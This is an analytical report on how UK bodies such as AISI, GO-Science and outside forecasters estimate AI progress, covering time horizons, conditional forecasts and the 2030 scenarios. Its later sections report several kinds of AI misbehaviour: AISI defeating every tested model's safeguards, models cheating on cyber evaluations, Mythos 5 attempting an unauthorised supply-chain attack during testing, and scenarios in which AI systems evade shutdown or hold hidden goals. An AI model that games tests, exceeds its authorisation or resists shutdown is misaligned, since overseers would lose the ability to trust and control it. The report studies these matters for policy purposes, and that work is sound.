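The Swift Centre has tried to turn forecasts into written policy advice. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, the organiser's account of a competition, describes how entrants received forecasts on five subjects, including AI agents, autonomous weapons and jobs, and then wrote short policy papers. Each paper set out options for a named political leader and recommended one, in a format like the one British officials use. The competition drew 29 entries, which were graded by judges with experience in fields such as national security and AI policy. The centre promised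 to help the best entrants reach decision-makers, but the account doesn't name any official who received a paper.

The organiser argues that most work on AI safety policy stops at identifying a problem and publicising it. Officials then have to notice the problem, tell senior leaders, wait for a response and draft options, and the idea can get lost at any stage. He therefore recommends giving decision-makers finished advice or even draft legislation, which he says has been very successful in his experience, though he gives no examples. This would save a busy department time, but a group that recommends a policy has an interest in forecasts that make the policy look good. Officials could reduce the risk of bias by having one group make the forecasts and another write the options.

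### The chance of an outcome if a policy is adopted

A minister choosing between options needs to know how each would change the future. Forecasters address this with conditional forecasts, which give the chance of an outcome if something else happens, such as a policy being adopted. The Forecasting Research Institute produces them to identify promising policies.

Suppose a Treasury minister is considering a rule that banks must keep enough trained staff to process payments if their AI systems fail. She asks an outside group how likely it is that, before 1 January 2030, an AI failure will stop a large British bank from making payments for at least 24 hours. The group puts the chance at 12% without the rule and 7% with it (all figures here are invented). If such a failure would cost £2 billion, the rule would reduce the expected loss by £100 million, which is 5% of £2 billion. The rule would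 therefore be worth adopting if it cost £60 million.

The average can hide an important disagreement. If half of the forecasters think the rule would reduce the chance by eight percentage points and the other half by two, the average is still five. But the rule has to reduce the chance by at least three points to justify its cost, so the second half think it is a waste of money. The briefing should explain why they disagree. Perhaps they have different views on whether staff who hardly ever process payments by hand could do so in an emergency.

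The wording of a conditional question can also reverse the answer. Suppose the forecasters see a 30% chance that the banks' AI systems are fragile and a 70% chance that they are robust. Parliament is more likely to pass the rule if the systems are fragile, because there will have been some alarming small failures.

| | Fragile systems (30%) | Robust systems (70%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a long failure without the rule | 26% | 6% | 12% |
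| Chance of a long failure with the rule | 14% | 4% | 7% |
| Chance that Parliament passes the rule | 80% | 20% | 38% |

If the group asks for the chance of a long failure "if Parliament passes the rule", a careful forecaster will treat the rule's passage as evidence that the systems are fragile. The chance of fragility rises from 30% to 63% (0.24/0.38), so the chance of a long failure is about 10% (0.63 × 14% + 0.37 × 4%). If Parliament does not pass the rule, the chance of fragility falls to about 10% and the chance of a long failure is about 8%. A minister comparing 10% with 8% would conclude that the rule makes long failures more likely, even though it reduces the risk for both fragile and robust systems.

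The group can avoid this by asking forecasters to imagine that Parliament decides by coin toss, so they can't infer anything about the banks from the decision. They would then answer 7% and 12%, the figures the minister needs.

Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. If Parliament passes the rule, nobody will see what would have happened without it, so the forecasters' 12% can't be marked right or wrong. A group could show that its forecasts for many adopted policies were well calibrated, but this would not prove that it was right about how much difference those policies made.

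### How good are forecasters at AI?

Supporters of forecasting can point to scored forecasts on questions with deadlines about a year away. The AI Digest surveyed 421 people on where AI would be by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the results in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The table gives some of these results, and its first four rows are scores on tests of AI models.

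| Subject | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cyber security contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

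The mathematics forecast looks remarkably accurate, though some people probably answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score to 24%. The forecasts would have been less useful to British cyber officials, because the median for Cybench was 20 points too low. This was partly because some people expected companies to avoid publicising how good their models were at hacking. The forecasters expected revenue to grow rapidly but still underestimated the total by almost half.

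The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers posed by its models, a subject closer to ministers' worries than a mathematics test. The median forecasts were 60% for cyber security, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' skill, and they had to predict a company's decisions as well as its models' abilities.

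Longterm Wiki reports that the Swift Centre had a Brier score of 0.115 (lower is better) on 13 public forecasts that closed in 2025. Several concerned unlikely events, such as a bird flu pandemic, and none of the examples Longterm Wiki gives is about AI. Without the individual forecasts, a department could not tell whether the centre had shown much skill. Someone who gave all 13 events an 8% chance would have scored 0.07 if only one happened, and someone who gave them all a 15% chance would have scored 0.13 if two did.

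Accuracy over one year is also weak evidence of accuracy over the next ten. Epoch AI compared respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task before 2030 with those who expected this later, and found that the two groups were about equally accurate about 2025. Officials could not have used the 2025 scores to decide which group to believe about the 2030s, when their disagreement would matter most.

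In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Nobody can check either forecast in time to help a minister. In 2026 the institute found that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. Critics can reasonably take this as a reason to distrust low estimates of the risk, but someone can expect very capable models and still think that people will keep control of them. The institute also found that progress on such tests explained little of the disagreement about AI's wider effects.

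Critics also complain that forecasters are too alike. The AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and the social network X. Some 73% of them claimed some experience in AI, and four-fifths of that group had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that the results would be "extremely bad". The Forecasting Research Institute tries to avoid this by recruiting experts who wouldn't normally use forecasting sites. Its panels have the opposite problem, since few of the experts expect AI to transform society as quickly as company leaders do. A department would learn more from seeing the two groups' forecasts separately than from averaging them.

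### Are the briefings worth paying for?

Some of the harshest critics of forecasting are good forecasters. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* is by a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a public prediction market. He estimates that people have spent thousands of person-years on forecasting, with tens of millions of dollars a year in funding, and argues that it has not proved very useful. He thinks it survives partly because it has become part of the culture of effective altruism, a charitable movement that pays for much of the work. A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program* thought that Metaculus and INFER had shown little public benefit to important decision-makers for their cost, and doubted that private influence made up for it.

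The institute's chief executive accepts part of the criticism. He has been underwhelmed by how well typical experts and superforecasters predict AI capabilities, and agrees that saying a forecast informed a policy is not enough. But he argues that important uses of the forecasts are confidential, and that the institute lets its funders assess them. The clearest public example of their use comes from outside government, where the institute's forecasts that most existing AI tests would soon be too easy helped persuade a large charitable funder to pay for better ones. That funder has also commissioned research from the institute, so it was more receptive than a government department would be.

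This means outsiders cannot tell whether these groups influenced the government in private or had no influence. DSIT could publish the questions it asked outside groups and the forecasts it received once the forecasts' deadlines had passed. Waiting until then would protect decisions still under discussion, and the department would learn which groups were worth consulting again.

Confidentiality also limits what outside forecasters can do, because officials often can't show them the most important documents. The institute expects AI systems to make good forecasts far cheaper, and projects that they could match the best human forecasters within about a year if recent trends continue. A department could then give a system confidential papers and ask it hundreds of conditional questions. The department might still want outsiders to write the questions and check the answers, particularly when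 the questions are about AI.

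## How does the AI Security Institute estimate where AI is heading?

Unlike most outside forecasting groups, AISI can base its view of the future on its own tests of unreleased models. It gives successive models the same tasks and fits a trend to their results. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and by May two new models had exceeded both trends. AISI warns against treating these trends as predictions, and it does not seem to have published any probabilities for future AI progress.

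### A mission to "minimise surprise"

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government launched in 2023. In its second progress report that October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said it expected a few companies to finish training models in the first half of 2024 that could produce "another significant jump" in capabilities. This forecast is hard to check because the Taskforce did not define a significant jump, and companies need not announce when they finish training a model.

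The government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Institute took over the testing and safety research (Markson, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, 2023), while DSIT's policy staff kept the job of finding uses for AI in public services. The Institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI" (DSIT, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023). DSIT expected the Institute's tests to give early warning of some of the most worrying risks. It also wanted the discussion of AI to become less speculative and more empirical, which may help explain why the Institute has preferred measuring models to estimating probabilities.

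If AISI tests a model a month before its release, ministers get only a month's warning of a dangerous ability, but a new law can take years. To warn them sooner, AISI has to estimate what models that don't exist yet will be able to do.

### The Strategic Awareness team

AISI has a team called Strategic Awareness that estimates where AI is heading. In April 2025 it advertised for a head of research (AISI, *Research Lead- Strategic Awareness*, 2025). Another copy of the advertisement, AISI's *Strategic Awareness*, describes the team's work as developing scenarios and tracking possible routes to AGI. Applicants had to be able to pass Developed Vetting, a high level of security clearance, so some of the work probably involves secret material.

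According to a separate AISI job advertisement, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness London, UK*, the team studies the main uncertainties about AI, watches for warning signs and writes briefs for senior decision-makers. AISI wanted people with deep knowledge of a relevant subject or of a method such as forecasting, quantitative modelling or national security indicators. AISI also helped the Government Office for Science with its June 2026 scenarios.

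Little of the team's work is public. AISI's website lists one post under the team's name, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from October 2025. It summarises a longer paper, *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues. They reviewed published research, interviewed experts inside and outside AISI, and held a workshop with AISI researchers to find out what still prevented AI from automating most cognitive work. They also chose eight indicators of progress.

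The obstacles include tasks whose results are hard to check, tasks that take people a long time, and a lack of original ideas. The researchers looked for evidence that AI was overcoming each one. For example, a model might win an essay prize awarded by human judges, or a leading journal might accept a paper written by AI. Either example could become a forecasting question with a named prize or journal and a deadline, but AISI's post gives no probabilities from the experts.

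Such probabilities would have been hard to use anyway, because AISI mostly interviewed people who think that making today's kind of model bigger will be enough to produce AGI. It chose them to examine the obstacles to AGI in the fairly near future, and it acknowledges that this leaves out part of expert opinion. The interviews can therefore help officials decide what to watch for, but they are poor evidence of how soon AGI will arrive. AISI had also paid for earlier interviews, in which Epoch AI asked researchers in 2024 how far AI might automate AI research.

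*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also recommends tracking indicators. It warns against treating them as trip wires that automatically trigger a response, and notes that AI has already crossed thresholds that would have seemed remarkable a few years ago. But officials who commit to nothing in advance can explain away each new sign. Ministers could agree beforehand that a certain result would prompt a policy review, without deciding the review's outcome.

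### From test results to a trend

AISI mainly measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software tasks, and AISI applies it to cyber security.

AISI starts with a fixed set of tasks in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. It then estimates how long each task would take a human expert. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, according to its May 2026 post on the method, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

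Each model attempts the tasks under the same limits, including a maximum of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Models tend to fail more often as tasks get longer, so AISI uses the results to estimate the task length at which the success rate falls to 80%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

AISI repeats this for successive models, keeps those that were the best at the time and fits an exponential curve to their horizons. The curve gives a doubling time. If the horizon today is *H* and the doubling time is *d* months, then extending the curve by *t* months gives a horizon of:

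*H* × 2^(*t*/*d*)

The table starts from a horizon of one hour. The first two doubling times are AISI's estimates for cyber tasks. AISI calculated the third from METR's software results up to early 2026.

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | Time to reach a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 hours | 8 hours | 43 months |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 hours | 34 hours | 25 months |
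| 4 months | 8 hours | 64 hours | 21 months |

After a year, models would be able to do a morning's work on the slowest trend and a full day's work on the fastest. After two years, the range would be from a day's work to more than a week's.

AISI has publicly extended such a trend at least once. METR had found that the horizon for software tasks was doubling about every seven months, and in an October 2025 post AISI wrote that extrapolating this "predicts" models that can complete month-long tasks half the time by 2030. From a horizon of 2.5 hours, a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) is six doublings away. That takes 42 months at seven months per doubling, but only 25 months at 4.2 months per doubling, the rate AISI later calculated from METR's results since late 2024. The choice of trend therefore moves the date by nearly a year and a half.

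### The first Trends Report

For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly with the rest of government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published the Frontier AI Trends Report on 18 December 2025. The UK government's factsheet on the report, *AI Security Institute* (2025), says the report was meant to "cut through hype and misinformation".

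AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 models and presents the results without naming the models. The table gives some of the main findings.

| Subject | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50% success |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40% success |
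| Length of cyber task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60% success |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below experts' score, 2022 | 60% above experts' score |
| Fixing problems in laboratory experiments | Below experts' score until mid-2024 | Almost 90% above experts' score |

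AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%. The best models scored 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%, so they still lost more than a third of the marks. Test scores are a poor basis for a long extrapolation because they cannot rise above 100%. A time horizon has no upper limit, although AISI can measure it only as far as its longest tasks allow.

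AISI also tested whether AI helps people who aren't scientists write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. One group used frontier models, and another used only the internet. The AI group's odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). As a hypothetical example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. This is better evidence of practical danger than a quiz score, but it measures the effect at one moment, so it doesn't show a trend.

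The self-replication tasks test skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers without permission, such as passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power. In reality, a model would have to complete many such steps in a row without anyone noticing. With a 60% chance at each of four steps, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. Its real chances would probably be lower, because the models did worst at the later stages.

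AISI also found that it could get past the safeguards of every system it tested, though some took far more work. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat one model's protection against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat that of another model, released six months later. AISI does not project this forty-fold rise forward, and two results are too few to establish a trend. If the effort kept rising at that rate for another two years, defeating the safeguards would take one expert an implausible 2,000 years or so of continuous work.

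In the report, AISI also looks ahead by measuring how far open models, which anyone can download, are behind the best closed ones. Using outside data, it put the gap at four to eight months. In July 2026 AISI published its own estimate of the gap in cyber abilities, which was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. If the gap stays the same, officials who see a worrying ability in a closed model have roughly four to seven months before criminals can download something similar and remove its safeguards. This estimate may be more useful to a minister than a doubling time because it concerns an ability that already exists.

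About the longer term, AISI says it is "plausible" that progress in the coming years "may" lead to AI that people widely accept as AGI. Neither word is on the Probability Yardstick, and the sentence doesn't specify a year.

AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions, but its website listed no second edition by late November 2026. It has instead published individual results more often, and the cyber figures show how quickly an annual report could go out of date.

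### From eight months to 4.7

The Trends Report estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles roughly every eight months. It calls this doubling time an upper bound, meaning that progress was probably at least that fast. The estimate dates from November 2025, and AISI got the same figure whether it required models to succeed 50% or 80% of the time.

In February 2026 AISI made a new internal estimate that models' horizon at 80% success had been doubling every 4.7 months. The estimate used models released since late 2024, when companies began to offer reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. When AISI published this figure in its May post, progress again appeared to be faster than estimated.

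AISI had by then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both had done much better than either trend implied. Only six tasks in the test set would take a person eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always completed five, and always completed the sixth when AISI removed the token limit. When a model never fails, testers can't find the task length at which it would start to fail, so AISI could give only very uncertain horizons for these two. It said it could not yet tell whether the results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

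AISI also found evidence that the jump was real in its tests on cyber ranges, simulated networks on which models must carry out a whole attack. In December 2025 it had reported that models still struggled on these ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. In the tests AISI reported in May, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in six. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second range that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. AISI couldn't calculate a trend from only two ranges.

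### How much depends on the method

Part of the fall from eight months to 4.7 may come from the choice of start date. The graph in the Trends Report begins in early 2023, whereas the February estimate begins in late 2024. Suppose the horizon doubled every 12 months for the first 21 months and every 4.7 months for the next eight. Over the whole 29 months, it would have doubled about 3.5 times, or once every 8.4 months. Both of AISI's figures could therefore describe much the same history. In that case, progress sped up in late 2024, rather than between November 2025 and February 2026 as a reader might infer from the dates of the estimates.

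The trend is also based on few models. AISI checked this by leaving out one model at a time, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months for the period before Mythos Preview. At those rates, a one-hour horizon would grow to between 5.3 and 7.6 hours in a year. This suggests that the trend does not depend heavily on any single model, but the range does not include errors in the tasks themselves.

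Errors in the human times could matter more. If AISI had overestimated every time by the same proportion, all the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would be right. If it had overestimated only the longest tasks, the trend would be too steep. For example, if an expert needed six hours for a task that AISI lists at 12, the graph would include a doubling that never happened. AISI has timed only a few people on the six longest tasks, so the human times are least reliable at the task lengths the newest models have reached.

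The token limit, by contrast, makes models look weaker than they are. AISI chose a low limit so that it could compare old and new models and still see some failures. In mid-2026 it tested higher limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models' horizon rose from roughly two hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the higher limit. A trend 60% steeper than a doubling every 4.7 months would double the horizon every 2.9 months, taking it from one hour to 17 in a year.

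A low token limit affects longer tasks most because they need more tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens needed rises with the time a human would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. It also roughly estimates that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens and an hour-long task needs millions. These estimates don't quite fit the formula, which implies that the hour-long task needs at most 60 times as many. Longer tasks do still need more tokens, and no model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million.

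The 14-hour figure is also somewhat uncertain. The longest task in May was 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, it got that figure by extending a curve beyond the tasks it had tested.

Cheating may have the opposite effect on the results, because a model that gets around a task without solving it could appear more capable than it is. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If newer models are better at cheating, this may account for some of the measured progress, though testers can remove these successes if they notice them.

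Even if AISI measured performance on its test set perfectly, the tests would still differ from real attacks. The tasks are narrow, and the ranges are small networks with no active defenders, where the model starts with access. AISI says its trend cannot show how models would do against defended systems. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* similarly cautions that real work is often more ambiguous than the test tasks behind the time horizons it uses. For example, Anthropic's Claude model did not make a profit when the company put it in charge of a vending machine.

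A time horizon also measures only what a model can do when told to, so AISI cannot use the doubling time alone to predict what a model might do unasked. In October 2026 AISI published an investigation of one such incident, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain during AISI's own cyber testing.

### What a probability would add

A fitted trend gives a single value for each future date, without a probability. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of one hour and a minister asks whether any model will reach eight hours within a year. The trend, a doubling every 4.7 months, gives 5.9 hours, so the answer seems to be no. A forecaster would allow for uncertainty about the doubling time. If she saw a 25% chance that it would be eight months, a 50% chance of 4.7 months and a 25% chance of four months or less, she would put the chance of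 reaching eight hours at 25% and the chance of reaching five hours at 75%.

Publishing probabilities makes it easier to learn from a surprise. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed better than AISI's trends implied, but AISI had not published how likely it thought this was, so outsiders can't tell whether its staff had put the chance of such a jump at one in three or one in fifty. A one-in-fifty estimate would be a much better reason to change the method.

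AISI says that the Trends Report "should not be read as a forecast" and that the curve in the May post "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". These warnings are fair, but they are hard to reconcile with AISI's stated reason for tracking the rate of progress, which is to inform how governments prepare for frontier AI. Nobody can use a rate to prepare for next year without some view on whether it will continue, and readers have to guess AISI's view if AISI doesn't state it.

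AISI does not appear to have published any probability forecasts about AI progress. Its Strategic Awareness team may have included some in its briefs to ministers, since it recruits people with forecasting skills. AISI's posts from October 2026 contain no obvious forecasts either. They cover the security of its own tests, good practice for AI developers, the Mythos 5 incident, and AI models for biology.

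AISI would be well placed to publish forecasts, such as the chance that by a certain date a model will exceed a given time horizon on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed token limit. Because it runs the tests, it could determine whether a forecast came true without the disputes over definitions that trouble other forecasters. It would be judging its own forecasts, though, so an outside body such as METR ought to check the results.

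### The International AI Safety Report

AISI also helps produce a report that looks further ahead. Countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to support a regular review of the science, and the British government asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February. AISI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, jointly serve as its secretariat, and nine AISI staff are listed as contributors. The independent writers had full control of the content, so the report does not represent AISI's view or the government's.

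In the first edition, published in January 2025, the writers said that AI could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly", as quoted in the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Final report of the IPCC of AI*. That range covers every outcome except no progress or decline. The writers soon found a yearly report too slow and began publishing shorter updates between editions, as they explained in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

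For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues used scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), the OECD considers four scenarios plausible on current evidence: progress stalls at about today's level, slows, continues or accelerates. Bengio and colleagues write in their summary that by 2030 progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. They have added the possibility of a standstill, which was the main omission from the earlier wording. They do not say in the summary which outcome is most likely.

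In the main text, Bengio and colleagues examine what could stop developers from using more computing power. At current growth rates, the largest training run in 2030 would use 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's did. They report that chip production could support 100,000 times as much. The largest runs would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of electricity, and the United States is probably building enough capacity for runs of about 10 gigawatts. They conclude that neither chips nor energy is likely to prevent growth at current rates before 2030, as long as companies keep investing.

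The summary gives energy as an example of something that could cause a slowdown, but the main text suggests paying more attention to whether investors will keep providing money. Even more computing power may not be enough. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4.5 model even though it had improved about as much as expected for its size, which suggests that a technically better model may not be worth its cost.

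The 2026 edition, which AISI staff helped to publish, also uses numerical forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. In one, the median expert forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030. Unlike a judgement that an outcome is "plausible", this forecast can be checked against actual electricity use.

The report relies on METR's estimates of how long a software task AI models can complete. It says that the best models of 2025 could complete tasks of 2.5 hours half the time, but only tasks of 20 to 30 minutes at 80% success. At the report's rate of one doubling every seven months, models would reach a given task length at 80% success about a year and a half after reaching it at 50%. That rate was for software tasks over several years, while AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months was for cyber tasks since late 2024. Still, in February 2026 ministers could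 read the slower figure in a report that AISI had helped to produce, in the same month that AISI was working out the faster one internally.

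## Why do the government's 2026 AI scenarios carry no probabilities?

AISI staff also helped with *AI Scenarios 2030*, the government's latest attempt to look several years ahead, which the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published in June 2026. The report describes five scenarios but does not estimate how likely any of them is. GO-Science's explanation is that the future of AI is too uncertain to settle by calculation. This is only partly convincing, because GO-Science judges how likely things are in many other parts of the report, and officials who have to choose between policies must take some view of the odds.

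### Five futures on three trajectories

GO-Science built the scenarios from six critical uncertainties and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The capability score reflects whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. In the table, a high score for security means safer AI, and a high score for displacement means AI replaces more workers.

| Scenario | Trajectory | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
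|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slowed | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slowed | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continued | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continued | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Taken off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what GO-Science considers plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means models substantially better than those of 2026. They are also rough, as GO-Science gives Slow Burn a 3 for access in the scenario itself and a 2 in an annex.

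In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power and good data, and current designs reach their limits. AI writes nearly all code, but skilled people are still better at open-ended work. A fall in AI share prices in 2028 ruins many start-ups. Public opposition and legal worries limit what organisations let AI do, and most job losses are among junior staff.

Progress also slows in Open Frontier, this time because conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best closed ones, and China becomes the main supplier outside the United States and Europe. Criminals and hostile states use AI to run hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Operators sometimes lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and avoid being shut down.

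AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks in both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most decisions, unemployment is stable, and allied countries agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market and firms replace staff quickly. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and much of the profit goes abroad. Because the two scenarios have the same capability score, a Treasury official can compare them to see how much the outcome depends on the way people use AI rather than on how capable it is.

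In the Take-Off scenario, AI automates AI research and from 2029 outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks. The economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, while unemployment rises above recession levels. The leading system has hidden goals, acquired by accident in training. It controls critical infrastructure because its makers, racing against China, dismissed warnings.

### What GO-Science changed

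GO-Science revised its 2023 scenarios because models had become far more capable, investment had grown and international politics had shifted. It replaced the AI Disappoints scenario with Slow Burn partly because AI was "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", which is a judgement of likelihood. It also cut the capability score of the AI "Wild West" scenario, now Open Frontier, from 3 to 1 to show that this future would be a slowdown.

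The 2026 scenarios fill two gaps in the 2023 set. Augmented Growth, which GO-Science added to balance risks with opportunities, scores 5 for international cooperation, while no 2023 scenario scored above 3. Take-Off combines concentrated control of AI with the lowest possible score for security.

The 2026 scenarios have a new gap, though, because the only one in which AI takes off also has the worst security and is tied for the worst cooperation. Officials therefore cannot use the set to test a policy in a world where AI improves extremely fast and stays under control. GO-Science also acknowledges that it generally assumes better AI will be used more widely, although laws, habits or limited access could keep use low.

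### The reason for leaving likelihoods out

GO-Science says that estimating the likelihood of each scenario was outside the report's scope. It separately explains that scenarios are for deep uncertainty, where people do not know the outcomes or even the range of possibilities. It contrasts this with risk, which it says can be resolved with more data or by calculating probabilities. A casino can calculate the odds at roulette because the wheel has spun many times, but there is no such record of repeated trials for frontier AI.

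For this reason, nobody can calculate a reliable probability of Take-Off, but a careful estimate could still be useful. Forecasters routinely give probabilities for events that have never happened. The harder problem, as in 2023, is that almost nobody has a track record of forecasting AI several years ahead.

GO-Science also seems to think that evidence can help people judge how likely each scenario is. It tells officials to ask how they would know whether the world was moving towards one scenario or another, and what they would need to measure. A measurement in 2027 that showed Open Frontier getting closer would raise the estimated probability of that scenario. GO-Science adds that scenarios help people distinguish possible and plausible futures from probable ones, which requires judging probability.

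A better reason for caution is that the scenarios, like the 2023 set, overlap, so their probabilities would not add up to 100%. They also assume no new British policies, so a probability for Transformation Economy would apply to a world in which unemployment reached recession levels and ministers introduced no new policies in response.

Neither problem is as serious for the three capability trajectories. By 2030, progress will have slowed, continued or accelerated, and if the boundaries are clear, only one of these can be true. British policy also has little effect on which one happens, since GO-Science says only American or Chinese laboratories have the means to achieve AGI in the next five years. GO-Science could have asked its experts how likely each trajectory was and left the five stories without numbers.

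### What "likely" and "expected" give away

GO-Science does state likelihoods for many trends. It says that by 2030 AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously and do a wider range of professional tasks. It expects AI to become the main source of continued productivity growth in Britain. It also judges that human-level abilities, particularly in dangerous fields such as cyber attack, will "likely" arrive before anyone has a robust way to make AI do what its operators intend. GO-Science's glossary does not define "likely", which means 55% to 75% on the Probability Yardstick.

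Some of these statements imply that some scenarios are more likely than others. For example, GO-Science expects the market for frontier AI to remain highly concentrated towards 2030. In the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, so GO-Science must consider that part of the scenario less likely than not. Readers have to infer this by comparing the key findings with the scenario.

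The names of the trajectories also imply a baseline. "Slowed" and "taken off" describe departures from the current trend, and the trajectory in which progress continues has the middle score of 3. Officials short of time will probably treat continuation as the central case. But a trend can be more likely to break than to last, so this baseline doesn't mean that GO-Science thinks continuation is the most likely outcome. Others may count two slowed scenarios, two continued and one taken off, and infer unintended probabilities of roughly 40%, 40% and 20%.

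In its first set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) was more open about which parts of the future it was fairly sure about. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) listed "drivers of change with more certainty" separately from the critical uncertainties. These drivers included better frontier models over the next few years and a few companies staying at or near the frontier. Readers could assume that they applied in all five scenarios.

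Early published reactions did not discuss the lack of probabilities. The law firm Lewis Silkin posted a short summary on the day of publication. Three weeks later, Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) described the scenarios and how departments should use them. It also said that "the government expects" the frontier market to stay highly concentrated. GO-Science had warned that its findings were not predictions or statements of policy, but its phrase "is expected to" could reasonably be read as stating an expectation.

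### Does task length double every seven months or every three?

GO-Science describes the speed of progress mainly with time horizons, the length of task AI can complete, a measure AISI uses for cyber tasks. It says in an annex that this length is doubling about every seven months "across many domains". It says in its introduction that the length of software task AI can complete with about 50% success rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

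These figures are inconsistent. Twelve hours is 180 times as long as four minutes, so the horizon would have doubled about 7.5 times in 23 months, or once every 3.1 months. If it had doubled every seven months, it would have reached only about 39 minutes by February 2026.

Most of the gap comes from the period used to fit the trend. The seven-month figure is from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025), which used models from 2019 onward. The paper added that progress might have accelerated since 2024, a caveat GO-Science left out. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three periods. The last column of the table extends each trend from 12 hours in February 2026 to a month of full-time work (167 hours).

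| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon reaches a month of work |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | Early 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | Mid-2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 |

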